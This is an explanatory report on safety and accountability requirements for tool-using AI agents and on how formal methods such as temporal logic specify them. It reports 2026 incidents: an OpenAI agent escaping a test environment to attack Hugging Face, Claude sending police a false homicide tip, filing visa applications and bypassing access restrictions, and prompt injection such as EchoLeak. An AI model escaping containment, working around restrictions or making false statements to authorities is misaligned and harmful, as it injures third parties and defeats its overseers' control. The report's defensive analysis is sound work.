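# Safety and accountability requirements for AI agents that act through tools, and how formal methods try to meet them

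## What separates an agent from a model that only answers?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by observing its surroundings, deciding what to do next and calling tools, which are outside programs that search a database, send a message or move money. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The same model can be used in a chatbot, where a person reads its output, or in an agent, where its output can trigger other software. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a program may do and checking or proving that it complies. Researchers now apply them to agents, hoping to meet four requirements: safety, accountability, adaptivity and compositionality (facts about the parts should support a conclusion about the whole).

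Suppose a shop gives its support agent five tools, which let it look up orders, check whether a return has arrived, issue refunds, read customer records and send email. A chatbot running the same model could only write replies.

### The loop

A customer writes that her £60 kettle arrived cracked, she has sent it back, and she wants a refund. Ordinary software sends the model this message, the shop's instructions, and a list of the five tools. The model produces a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and returns the result, the model produces its next request, and this repeats until the model writes a final reply or something stops the run.

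Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, put one turn of this loop into two equations:

a_t = π(o_t, m_t; θ)

m_{t+1} = μ(m_t, o_t, a_t)

The subscript t counts the turns. The observation o_t is whatever has just come in: at first the customer's message, later the result of a lookup. The memory m_t is what the agent holds at that point, such as the shop's instructions and the conversation so far. The policy π is the rule that turns an observation and a memory into an action a_t, and θ stands for the underlying model. While the model stays the same one can leave θ out and write a_t = π(o_t, m_t). The function μ produces the memory for the next turn from the old memory, the new observation and the action just chosen; it may keep everything, or shorten it, or throw some of it away. (The equals sign in the equation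 for π simplifies matters a little. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same message on two days can lead to two different actions.)

An action in this notation can be a tool call, a message to a person or another agent, or plain text. Tool calls get a further line of their own:

s_{t+1} ~ T(· | s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the world outside the agent, and T gives the probability of each possible next state after the agent acts. The agent never sees s_t, only o_t. For example, the shop's system may list the kettle as returned when the box on the shelf holds a brick. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) use a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for making decisions when the state can't be observed directly. They note that it mainly fits agents that learned by trial and reward.

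A chatbot fits the equations for π and μ because it has observations, a memory of the conversation and a rule for what to output. It has no T, because all its actions are text, which changes the world only if a person reads it and acts on it.

A *side effect* is a change that a tool call leaves behind outside the agent. A *trace* is the ordered record of one run: observations, tool calls, results and any approvals. The kettle case might leave this one:

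| Turn | Observation | Action | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | Look up the order | None |
| 2 | Order record: kettle, £60, delivered | Check the return | None |
| 3 | Return received yesterday | Refund £60 | £60 leaves the shop's account |
| 4 | Payment confirmed | Email the customer | A message reaches her inbox |

Qi and colleagues use a record similar to the trace, called a trajectory, which lists observations, actions and rewards. A deployed support agent receives no rewards, and approvals matter more for accountability. A trace of this kind omits the memory m_t. Someone who has the starting memory can recompute m_t turn by turn if μ follows a fixed procedure, but not if μ uses a model to summarise old messages. In that case, nobody can later determine what text the model was given when it chose the refund unless the log also includes the summaries.

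### Which parts are learned

It helps to distinguish the model, the agent framework, the tools and the environment. Only the model's behaviour is learned in training, so nobody can work out its rules by reading code. The agent framework is the ordinary software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its tool calls and stores its memory. The tools are usually ordinary software too; the shop's refund tool would work the same way if a clerk used it. The environment is everything the tools interact with, such as the order database, the bank, the warehouse and the customers.

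When an agent issues a refund, the model only writes text in a fixed format that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The framework reads that text and calls the payment system. Before the framework makes that call, plain code can check the request and refuse it. Much of what formal methods can do for agents depends on this check, because it is far easier to prove things about a few hundred lines of code than about a neural network.

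The division between the model and the software around it is less clean in real products. A framework may call a model to compress its memory, and a "tool" may be another agent, so parts that look like ordinary software can also be learned. The division is also hard to see from outside. Ali and colleagues describe a global bank where a panel of staff watched vendors' demonstrations and scored ten agent platforms on nine qualities, including memory, planning, tool use and explainability. Eight of the nine scores tracked the total almost perfectly (rank correlations of 0.93 or more), though qualities such as memory management and support for communication standards have no obvious reason to vary together across such different products. Ali and colleagues concluded that the panel had in effect measured about one and a half things, mainly how good the demonstration looked. A buyer in that position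 can hardly tell whether a good result came from the model or from the software around it.

### Where the definitions disagree

The bank in that study defines agentic AI as systems that achieve goals for a user or another system by autonomously working out and executing a sequence of actions "that invoke other systems and change their state". Ali and colleagues emphasize the autonomous sequence and the change of state. In their view, the change of state separates agents from conversational assistants and raises the risk.

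Qi and colleagues require more of an agentic system. It must have persistent objectives, perceive its environment, plan over multiple steps and act through tools to affect external systems. It must also reflect on outcomes and adapt its internal state. It must do all this "under explicit human oversight" and within privacy, security and operational limits.

If the shop's agent starts afresh with every customer, it plainly meets the bank's definition. It is doubtful whether it meets the one from Qi and colleagues, because its objective lasts for one conversation and it carries nothing over to the next. (Agents that carry things over by rewriting their own memory raise other difficulties.) Read literally, the clause about oversight would mean that a system that issues refunds with nobody watching is not agentic, yet people worry most about such systems. Oversight seems better treated as a requirement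 for agents than as part of their definition.

Both definitions require an effect on other systems, so they exclude an agent that has only lookup tools. In practice, the term is used more broadly. One of the three workloads on which the bank tested its platforms was document retrieval, where a system finds passages and answers from them, and Ali and colleagues write that such retrieval underpins most agent workloads in companies. Reading can also lead to harm, because once the shop's agent has opened a customer's record, her address is in m_t and the next email can send it outside the shop. The broader usage is more convenient for thinking about safety. It counts as an agent anything that pursues a goal over several steps by observing, deciding and calling tools, and it treats what those tools can change as a separate question.

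Even on that usage, being an agent is a matter of degree. Ali and colleagues rank automation by how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task is decided while the system runs, rather than fixed beforehand by its designers. Robotic process automation is at the fixed end. It clicks through screens by set rules and breaks when someone redesigns the screen. Further along, they distinguish an agentic workflow, where designers fix the order of steps and the model fills in some of them, from an agentic system, where the model decides the order itself.

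The shop could build its support desk with different degrees of autonomy. In a cautious version, code looks up the order and checks the return, and the model only drafts the email. In a freer version, the model chooses the tools and the sequence in which to use them, but a member of staff approves each refund. In a still freer version, the model issues refunds of up to £100 on its own. Most of the deployments Ali and colleagues observed in companies were workflows with some agentic steps, and they advise buyers to look for the minimum autonomy that reliably gets the job done.

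This distinction measures autonomy, but harm depends just as much on the tools. A fixed workflow that asks the model one yes-or-no question and makes a payment if the answer is "yes" has very little autonomy, but it can still empty the account.

### A wrong answer and a wrong refund

Suppose the model misreads the return record and concludes that the customer has sent back a kettle when she hasn't. The chatbot wrongly tells her "your refund is on its way", which may annoy her, but the shop can correct it with another message. The agent, however, has already refunded the £60. The shop can ask for the money back, but that takes staff time and uses up goodwill, and it may not work. This difference is also one of degree, since a customer who bins the kettle on the chatbot's advice can't undo that, but with the chatbot a person has at least had the chance to doubt the answer before anything happened.

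The mistake also affects later decisions. After the refund, the order record reads "refunded", and the agent observes that record at the next turn and emails a confirmation. A week later, another run of the same agent, a bookkeeping program or a clerk reads the record and treats it as correct. Qi and colleagues warn that a small error early in a trajectory can cascade into high-impact actions, and Ali and colleagues make the same point about errors that pass into records and later decisions. In terms of the loop, a wrong action a_t changes the state s_{t+1} and therefore the observation o_{t+1}, which enters the memory the agent uses to choose all its later actions. A chatbot's mistake can also mislead it later, but mostly within the same conversation.

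An agent that handles a shop's email reads messages from strangers, and some of those messages will contain hidden instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It works because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between what to obey and what only to consider. Qi and colleagues point out that such an attack on a chatbot may produce misleading text, while on an agent with tools it can lead to stolen data, unauthorised code or irreversible actions. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that came to light in 2025 and has since been patched. A specially written email could cause the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

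### The incidents of 2026

The best-known cases of 2026 began in AI companies' own tests, without an attacker. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had left a closed test environment during a security test and reached the internet. The agent then targeted Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models and datasets, according to Cameron (2026) in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Fortune (2026) described the result as a breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has identified from its models, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model used only internally. OpenAI at first treated the incident as a security problem, but later concluded that its models had used misaligned strategies, ones their developers did not want,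 to solve hard tasks. In late August it published its findings in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with plans for better security and monitoring and a link to a separate report by the evaluation group METR.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Fortune reported that the company checked 141,006 evaluation runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which the model had reached the open internet from inside a test, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Few people would worry about a chatbot that gave one bizarre answer in 47,000, but the same rate matters more for a system that can reach someone else's server on every run.

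That review concerned cybersecurity tests. A different kind of run had already gone wrong on 18 July, but this became public only on 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One Philadelphia police page asked the public for tips about an unsolved homicide, and the model filled in the form and sent it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

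Those few sentences would have been fiction in a chat window, but submitting them meant making a false statement to the police about a real killing.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reported that the police heard of it on 7 October and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". So the logs held a record of the tip from the first night, but nobody acted on it for more than two months. The tip itself had gone to spam, and no investigator received it.

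The October report also describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Claude also got around limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) counts 20 visa applications filed through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had not processed any of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal, and nothing in the press coverage contradicts that. But a spam filter and a slow queue, neither of which Anthropic controlled, helped limit the impact.

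Anthropic attributes most of these actions to what it calls persistence, meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police tip fits that description badly, because nothing blocked the model and the written instructions did not cover the form.

Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches cases like these. It also notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. On the day of the report, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) wrote in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the incidents had led the administration to impose a reporting mandate.

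## Which requirements follow from acting, and who imposes them?

A shop that lets software pay out money must meet four requirements that it could mostly ignore with a chatbot. The agent must stay within limits over a whole run (safety), and somebody must answer for what it does (accountability). It must cope with change without losing the properties the shop has checked (adaptivity). The shop must also be able to infer something about the whole system from what it knows about the parts (compositionality). Each requirement follows from a feature of the loop. Public bodies have begun to ask for parts of all four, though most of these bodies only advise.

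### From the loop to the requirements

Safety follows from T, the effect of an action on the world outside. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as the extent to which an agent's actions remain within operational, physical, legal and procedural limits. Many of these limits concern the order of actions or their total, so a check that looks at each action alone will miss breaches. For example, the shop permits one £60 refund for the kettle but not two, and the second request looks exactly like the first. An agent can also leak a customer's address through a lookup and an email that the shop allows individually. The shop could test this requirement: *the agent refunds an order only after the warehouse has recorded the return, and its refunds for that order never exceed what the customer paid.* A single trace can reveal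 a refund made without a recorded return, but checking the refund total requires the traces of every run that touched the order.

An AI agent spends other people's money on their authority, usually through a credential such as a password or access key, and this creates the need for accountability. If the agent logs in as Priya from customer service and refunds a kettle, the payment log shows that Priya did it. If the refund was wrong, an investigator can't tell from the log whether Priya or the agent was responsible. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for online identity, compares this practice to giving another person your password. Its members report seeing the practice at private equity firms, whose AI assistants sign in to document stores and email systems.

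The shop's accountability requirement might be: *for any refund, the shop can show within one working day which agent issued it, what the agent had read beforehand, and which person or company authorised the agent to pay.* Al-Refai and colleagues would also accept a trail that ends at a "system component". That helps the engineer fix the fault, but a component can't repay anyone, so the trail should end with a person or company.

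Adaptivity is needed because neither the surroundings nor the memory stays still. The courier may start logging returns two days late, and an agent that can't adjust will tell honest customers that they never sent anything back. Meanwhile the agent's own notes change what it does next. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard from the car industry, under which engineers define the conditions a system is built for, detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback. The shop's version would be: *the agent follows a new returns policy from the next case onwards, and after any change to its model, tools or memory it still passes every refund test it passed before.*

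Compositionality matters because the shop assembles its agent from other people's parts. The model may come from one company, the framework from another and the payment tool from a bank. Suppose the refund tool pays only when an order is marked "returned", and the courier's own agent marks an order "returned" when a driver scans the parcel. Both follow their rules, but the shop refunds a kettle that is still in a van. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which one agent's actions become another's observations, so minor errors spread through the network. A testable claim is that *if every tool and agent follows its own written rule, the shop's refund rule holds whenever they work together*. The kettle refund is a counterexample in which every part followed its rule, but somebody had written those rules badly.

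Al-Refai and colleagues group the requirements differently, under five headings: safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy with security. Transparency mostly serves accountability, and the shop can write privacy as a safety rule ("no customer's address leaves the shop"). Al-Refai and colleagues have no separate heading for compositionality, but they do want separate assessments of each agent and of the trust between agents.

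### How small risks add up over a run

Suppose each step of a run has a probability p of breaking a rule, and the steps are independent, so that what happens at one has no bearing on the others. A run of n steps stays clean only if every step does, so the probability of at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 20, the chance of a clean run is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so P is about 18%. A system advertised as having "99% safe actions" may therefore break a rule for nearly one customer in five. P would be about 4% for the four-step kettle case and 63% for a run of 100 steps. To hold a 20-step run to a 1% risk, the shop would need to reduce the risk per step to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

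Steps in a real run are rarely independent. If the model misreads the return record early on, it may act on the misreading for the rest of the run. When each step carries a 1% risk averaged over all runs, P can be anywhere from 1% to 20%. It is 1% if one run in a hundred has a violation at every step and the others have none, and 20% if no run contains more than one violation.

The expected number of violations per run is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 in every case, so the shop should expect about 2,000 violations over 10,000 runs. These would occur in about 1,800 runs if the steps are independent, and in 100 runs if violations always come together. Whether spread-out or clustered violations are worse depends on the harm. Twenty wrong emails to one customer are mostly a nuisance, but twenty wrong payments in one run could empty an account before anyone notices.

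The 1% can also be the risk at a step given that the run has been clean so far, which is what a tester measures by stopping each run at its first violation. If that risk is 1% at every step, P is again 18%, but without assuming independence, because the chance of a clean run is the product of the twenty conditional chances of a clean step. The risk may rise, however, as small mistakes that aren't violations in themselves collect in the agent's memory, and Al-Refai and colleagues warn of errors accumulating over the loop in this way. If the risk rose by a tenth of a percentage point per step, from 1% at the first to 2.9% at the twentieth, P would be about 33%.

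Failures in different runs can also be related. A thousand runs of the same model may share a blind spot, while two clerks will often have different ones, and a customer who discovers a wording that gets an undeserved refund can post it online for others to use. No per-step risk figure covers the double refund, because each of the two requests would pass a check on its own.

### Where the requirements conflict

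An agent can satisfy the shop's safety rule by never issuing a refund. An overly strict check also blocks legitimate refunds, though fewer of them. If the payment software refuses every refund that lacks a warehouse scan, customers whose parcels missed the scanner don't get their money back. One has to measure how much useful work a particular check prevents.

An agent can ask a person for approval instead of refusing, but in *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Fisher and Galluzzo warn of "consent fatigue". They compare it to an attack in which a thief sends someone login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often teaches its users to click "allow" without reading. This also weakens accountability, because the log will name a member of staff who approved the refund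 even though nobody really reviewed it. Some AI companies are trying out "flight plans", where the user approves a whole plan of action at once. This reduces the number of prompts, but the user has to foresee more.

Adaptation invalidates earlier checks. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 500 randomly chosen past cases on Monday and finds no violation. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the violation rate is below about 0.6%. On Wednesday the agent stores a note that regular customers dislike waiting for the warehouse. Because a_t = π(o_t, m_t), the same message can now lead to a different action, and Monday's test covered the agent only with its earlier memory. A supplier who updates the model overnight causes the same problem by changing θ. The shop could freeze both the memory and the model, but then the agent would never learn about the courier's late scans.

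Full logs endanger privacy. To explain the kettle refund, the shop needs the customer's message, her order and whatever else the agent read, which may include her address and past purchases. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) say in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that keeping an agent's behaviour consistent across deployments will probably mean recording and comparing its interactions, which brings risks of surveillance. Fisher and Galluzzo note that people often leave access keys unprotected in logs, so a thief who steals the shop's log may also be able to use its refund tool. Keeping logs for a short time and letting few people read them reduces these risks, but the logs may be gone before a late investigation starts. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, found the false police tip only after 72 days.

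### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It has no separate category for agents, and its most relevant duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically in logs, which the organisations using them must generally keep for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the systems effectively, including by interrupting them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

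These duties cover much of safety and accountability, and other articles of the Act touch on the remaining two requirements. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again, unless the provider had set out the change at the first assessment. This is a sensible legal answer to the conflict between adaptation and earlier checks, though it suits planned updates better than an agent that rewrites its own notes every day. For compositionality, the Act requires written agreements under which component suppliers give the provider the information it needs to comply. The provider must still work out what that information implies for the whole system.

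The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on uses such as hiring and credit. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, so a company should check the amended text for its date. The kettle shop would probably be exempt from these duties anyway, because refunding small purchases isn't a listed use, but a bank that used the same model and framework for loan applications would have to meet them.

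A separate part of the Act requires companies that develop the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission takes "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and neither is the Code of Practice that OpenAI and others have signed. But only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer would be unwise to ignore its interpretation.

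### What official guidance recommends

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. The framework advises organisations to assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and equip users to use agents responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, whether they built or bought them. For example, a shop that lawfully ignored the framework could still be held accountable for a wrong refund its agent issued.

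American guidance has concentrated on identity. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, was still asking basic questions. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), sought views on how a company might identify its agents and how they differ from other software. Drawing on the replies, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent narrow, short-lived access and its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. They also favour emerging standards under which authority shrinks as one agent passes a task to the next. Most of this serves accountability, and the narrow access also serves safety. They promised a further post on the principles behind durable agent design, and Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October.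 Neither blog post creates a legal duty.

Fisher and Galluzzo admit that dealings with consumers are harder. The kettle customer might give her own AI assistant her password and send it to the shop's website, and the shop would struggle to tell the assistant from her. A reader commenting under the post raises a different problem. Over a whole run, an agent may gradually depart from what the person originally authorised by switching tools and handing over subtasks, even if every identity is known and every permission is valid.

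According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies also treats each agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges, and adds a registry of all active agents. The registry is meant to catch "orphaned agents", which keep their permissions when no one is responsible for them any more. An example would be an agent that the shop set up for the Christmas rush and forgot in January.

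The summer's incidents prompted more demanding advice. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls these "super intelligence" agents, but its definition would fit the shop's agent too. For safety, the agencies recommend limiting access to what the task needs, permitting only a short list of network destinations and having a quick way to terminate the agent. Instructions should also spell out the bounds of the task. Anthropic's fell short on this when Claude sent the police its tip. For accountability, the agencies recommend preserving evidence and notifying the government and affected parties. Developers should verify containment before restarting an agent after an incident, and should confine communication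 between agents to intended channels. Limiting how agents can interact is easier than showing that their interactions are safe.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls, and they list unauthorised financial transactions among the examples. They exclude actions that result from prompt injection, because an attacker did instruct those. So if the shop's agent paid out £5,000 through its own misjudgement, that could count as a control incident. The same payment would not count if the agent had obeyed a line hidden in an email, though the shop would lose just as much. The distinction helps in deciding what to repair and whom to pursue, provided the shop kept a record of where the instruction came from.

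Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. Under the playbook, developers should coordinate with affected parties and create channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the objection seems right in one respect, because these practices are voluntary and victims can't enforce them.

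### What American legislators propose

A proposal in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and states could set stricter rules.

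The sponsors' announcement doesn't mention liability to victims, but Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Such a rule would presumably have helped a company in Hugging Face's position after July. It is less clear who would be liable for a wrong refund at the shop, where the developer supplied the model but the shop chose the tools, limits and instructions. The draft currently imposes no obligations.

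### Does anyone require a formal proof?

None of these rules appears to require a formal proof. Voluntary guidance can't require one, and the SAFE AI Act isn't law. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act calls for testing high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. These are statistical criteria, so a provider can comply without a proof, though it may offer one as part of its evidence.

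American guidance comes closest, because NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers write a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios and build infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Software can apply such a policy only if somebody has written it precisely, and formal methods start from precise rules. Even so, the agencies recommend checking the controls through testing and simulated attacks.

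Al-Refai and colleagues want regulators and engineers to ask for more evidence of safety. Besides hazard analysis and trials, they accept formal constraints and runtime monitors (programs that check an agent's actions as it runs). They find formal verification and runtime monitoring poorly integrated in all four fields they survey, which range from power grids to communication networks. They propose graded certification like that used in aviation, with common standards of evidence across fields. A regulator could then demand a proof for the software that caps payments at a bank and accept ordinary testing for a kettle shop's software.

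### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

All these rules rest on the assumption that people will build agents and then control them. Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, argue that one kind of agent should not be built. They sort systems into five levels by what the model decides. The shop examples are this report's additions.

| Level | What the model decides | At the shop |
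|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does | Words the confirmation email |
| Router | Which fixed path the program takes | Answers "refund or reject?" |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Picks the refund tool and the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Handles the whole kettle case |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own payment program and runs it |

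Mitchell and colleagues argue that people give up some control at each level of autonomy, and that risk grows as they do. Language models make mistakes at every level. At the lower levels, a mistake leads to a bad sentence or a bad choice of tool, but over many steps mistakes compound. An agent that can write and run any code could also override the controls that people placed on it. Misplaced trust increases these risks. For example, if a hijacked agent leaks someone's confidential data, the attacker can use it to harm that person's finances and choose further targets. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a more autonomous assistant can do more for its user, but conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

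They reached this view by comparing the benefits and risks for each value, using research papers, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. The result is a reasoned classification, not a measurement of how often systems at each level cause harm. Like the ranking by Ali and colleagues, the levels leave out what the tools can do.

One reply is that autonomy comes in degrees and engineers can limit it. Ali and colleagues advise looking for the minimum autonomy that reliably does the job, and NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment where they can execute code without reaching much else. Mitchell and colleagues have already conceded part of this. Their text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints", which excludes a coding agent inside a sandbox. Their table, however, counts any model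 that creates and runs new code, so their objection would extend to the coding assistants that programmers use every day. The definition in the text is more defensible, and it turns much of the dispute into the factual question of whether the constraints hold.

The limits placed on agents sometimes fail. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped and attacked the company where Mitchell and colleagues had written their paper. NIST, NSA and CISA now tell developers to design their controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An agent that can run arbitrary code and has some path to the internet is therefore "bounded" only if none of the software in its way has a flaw or misconfiguration it can exploit, and the case for not building such an agent is fairly strong.

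The shop is in an easier position. It can give the refund tool a separate account holding £2,000, with no overdraft, at a bank whose software the agent can't change. The shop then can't lose more than £2,000 in refunds before a person tops up the account, whatever the model decides and however many steps it takes.

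## How is a safety requirement written so that a machine can check it?

Capping the refund account at £2,000 limits what the shop can lose, but the agent can still refund a kettle that nobody sent back. To rule that out, the shop needs a *specification*, a statement of what the agent may or must do that is precise enough for a program to check. "Be careful with refunds" is too vague to be one. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) builds a specification from a model of the agent's run, a logic for writing rules, and the basic predicates that the rules use.

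Engineers can model an agent's run as a log of events. A shop might log every lookup, return check, refund and email, with the order number and amount, and ignore everything else, including the text the model writes while planning. Rules can then refer only to logged events, so two agents that produce the same log keep or break the same rules, whatever else they did. Engineers can also describe a system by its state, such as "order 4821 has been returned but not refunded". This approach is attractive for permissions and limits because established tools, such as the specification language TLA+, support it. Barke and Murali expect trouble with states when an agent splits a job among sub-agents that work in different orders, because there may be no single description that fits every intermediate moment.

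The logic includes words such as "not", "always" and "until". Barke and Murali think people should choose a logic mainly for the algorithms that come with it. People can convey a rule in English, or write a program if they already know how to check the rule. A formula is worth writing because general-purpose tools can check it against any log and combine it with other formulas.

A predicate is a basic statement that is true or false at a given point in the log, such as "this event is a refund" or "the amount is at most £60". Ordinary code can evaluate both of these. Other predicates need judgement, such as "rotten food", Barke and Murali's example for a cooking agent. Developers often ask a language model to evaluate these. This is easy to do, but a formula that uses them is no more reliable than the model's answers. Even if every predicate is evaluated correctly, the formula may not express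 what the shop's staff meant.

### Safety and liveness

A *safety property* is a rule that something bad never happens, such as "no refund before the return arrives". A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer gets an answer". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a property P as a set of infinite executions, namely those that comply, and they count a program that stops as repeating its final state forever. Write σ_i for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if

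σ ∉ P ⟹ for some i, σ_i β ∉ P for every continuation β

Every violation of a safety property happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in P. For example, no finite beginning can break the rule that a customer eventually gets an answer, because a customer who has waited 50 turns may still get one at turn 51.

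Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent holds back the refund until the return arrives, and the return does arrive" combines a safety property that forbids a refund before the return arrives with a liveness property that requires the return to arrive at some point.

The distinction matters because a program that watches a run can catch a safety violation as it happens. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for tool calls, a rule can block a call only if it has a *bad prefix*, a beginning of a run after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. All other rules are checked after the run ends. Adding a deadline can turn one of these other rules into a safety property. For example, "the customer gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property because it is violated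 once ten steps pass without an answer.

The word "liveness" is ambiguous for agents because their runs end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that mathematicians often reserve the term for properties that can't be decided from any finite run. A finished support case, however, shows whether the customer got an answer. For agents, people mostly use the term loosely, for rules that can be judged only when the run ends.

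### Temporal logic on a four-event trace

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for rules about order and time. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes infinite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi study the version for finite traces, LTLf, which adds four main operators to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). In the letters that *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) and many other works use, they are:

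| Formula | When it is true at a given event |
|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | There is a next event, and φ is true there |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later event |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later event |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or at some later event, and φ is true at every event before that one |

The shop's ordering rule becomes

(¬refund U returned) ∨ G ¬refund

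The left half alone would require a return to arrive in every run, which is the liveness part of Alpern and Schneider's decomposition. The right half removes that requirement by allowing any run without a refund.

Here is the kettle case with its events numbered from 0. "Returned" is true when the agent's check confirms that the warehouse has the kettle.

| Position | Event | refund | returned |
|---|---|---|---|
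| 0 | Order lookup | false | false |
| 1 | Return check: kettle received | false | true |
| 2 | Refund of £60 | true | false |
| 3 | Confirmation email | false | false |

The formula ¬refund U returned is true at position 0 if "returned" is true at some position and no refund came earlier. "Returned" is true at position 1, and the only earlier position, 0, has no refund, so the left half is true. The right half is false because of the refund at position 2, but an "or" is true when either half is true, so the trace complies.

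If positions 1 and 2 are swapped, the agent pays first and checks afterwards. "Returned" is then true only at position 2, after the refund at position 1, so the left half fails. The right half fails too. No event after position 1 could change this verdict, so the first two events form a bad prefix.

Some formulas also change meaning when traces are finite. On an infinite run, G F saved means that the agent saves its work again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it is equivalent to "saved is true at the last event". A developer who used this formula to make an agent save regularly would accept a run that saved only once, at the end, and reject one that saved every minute and then sent an email.

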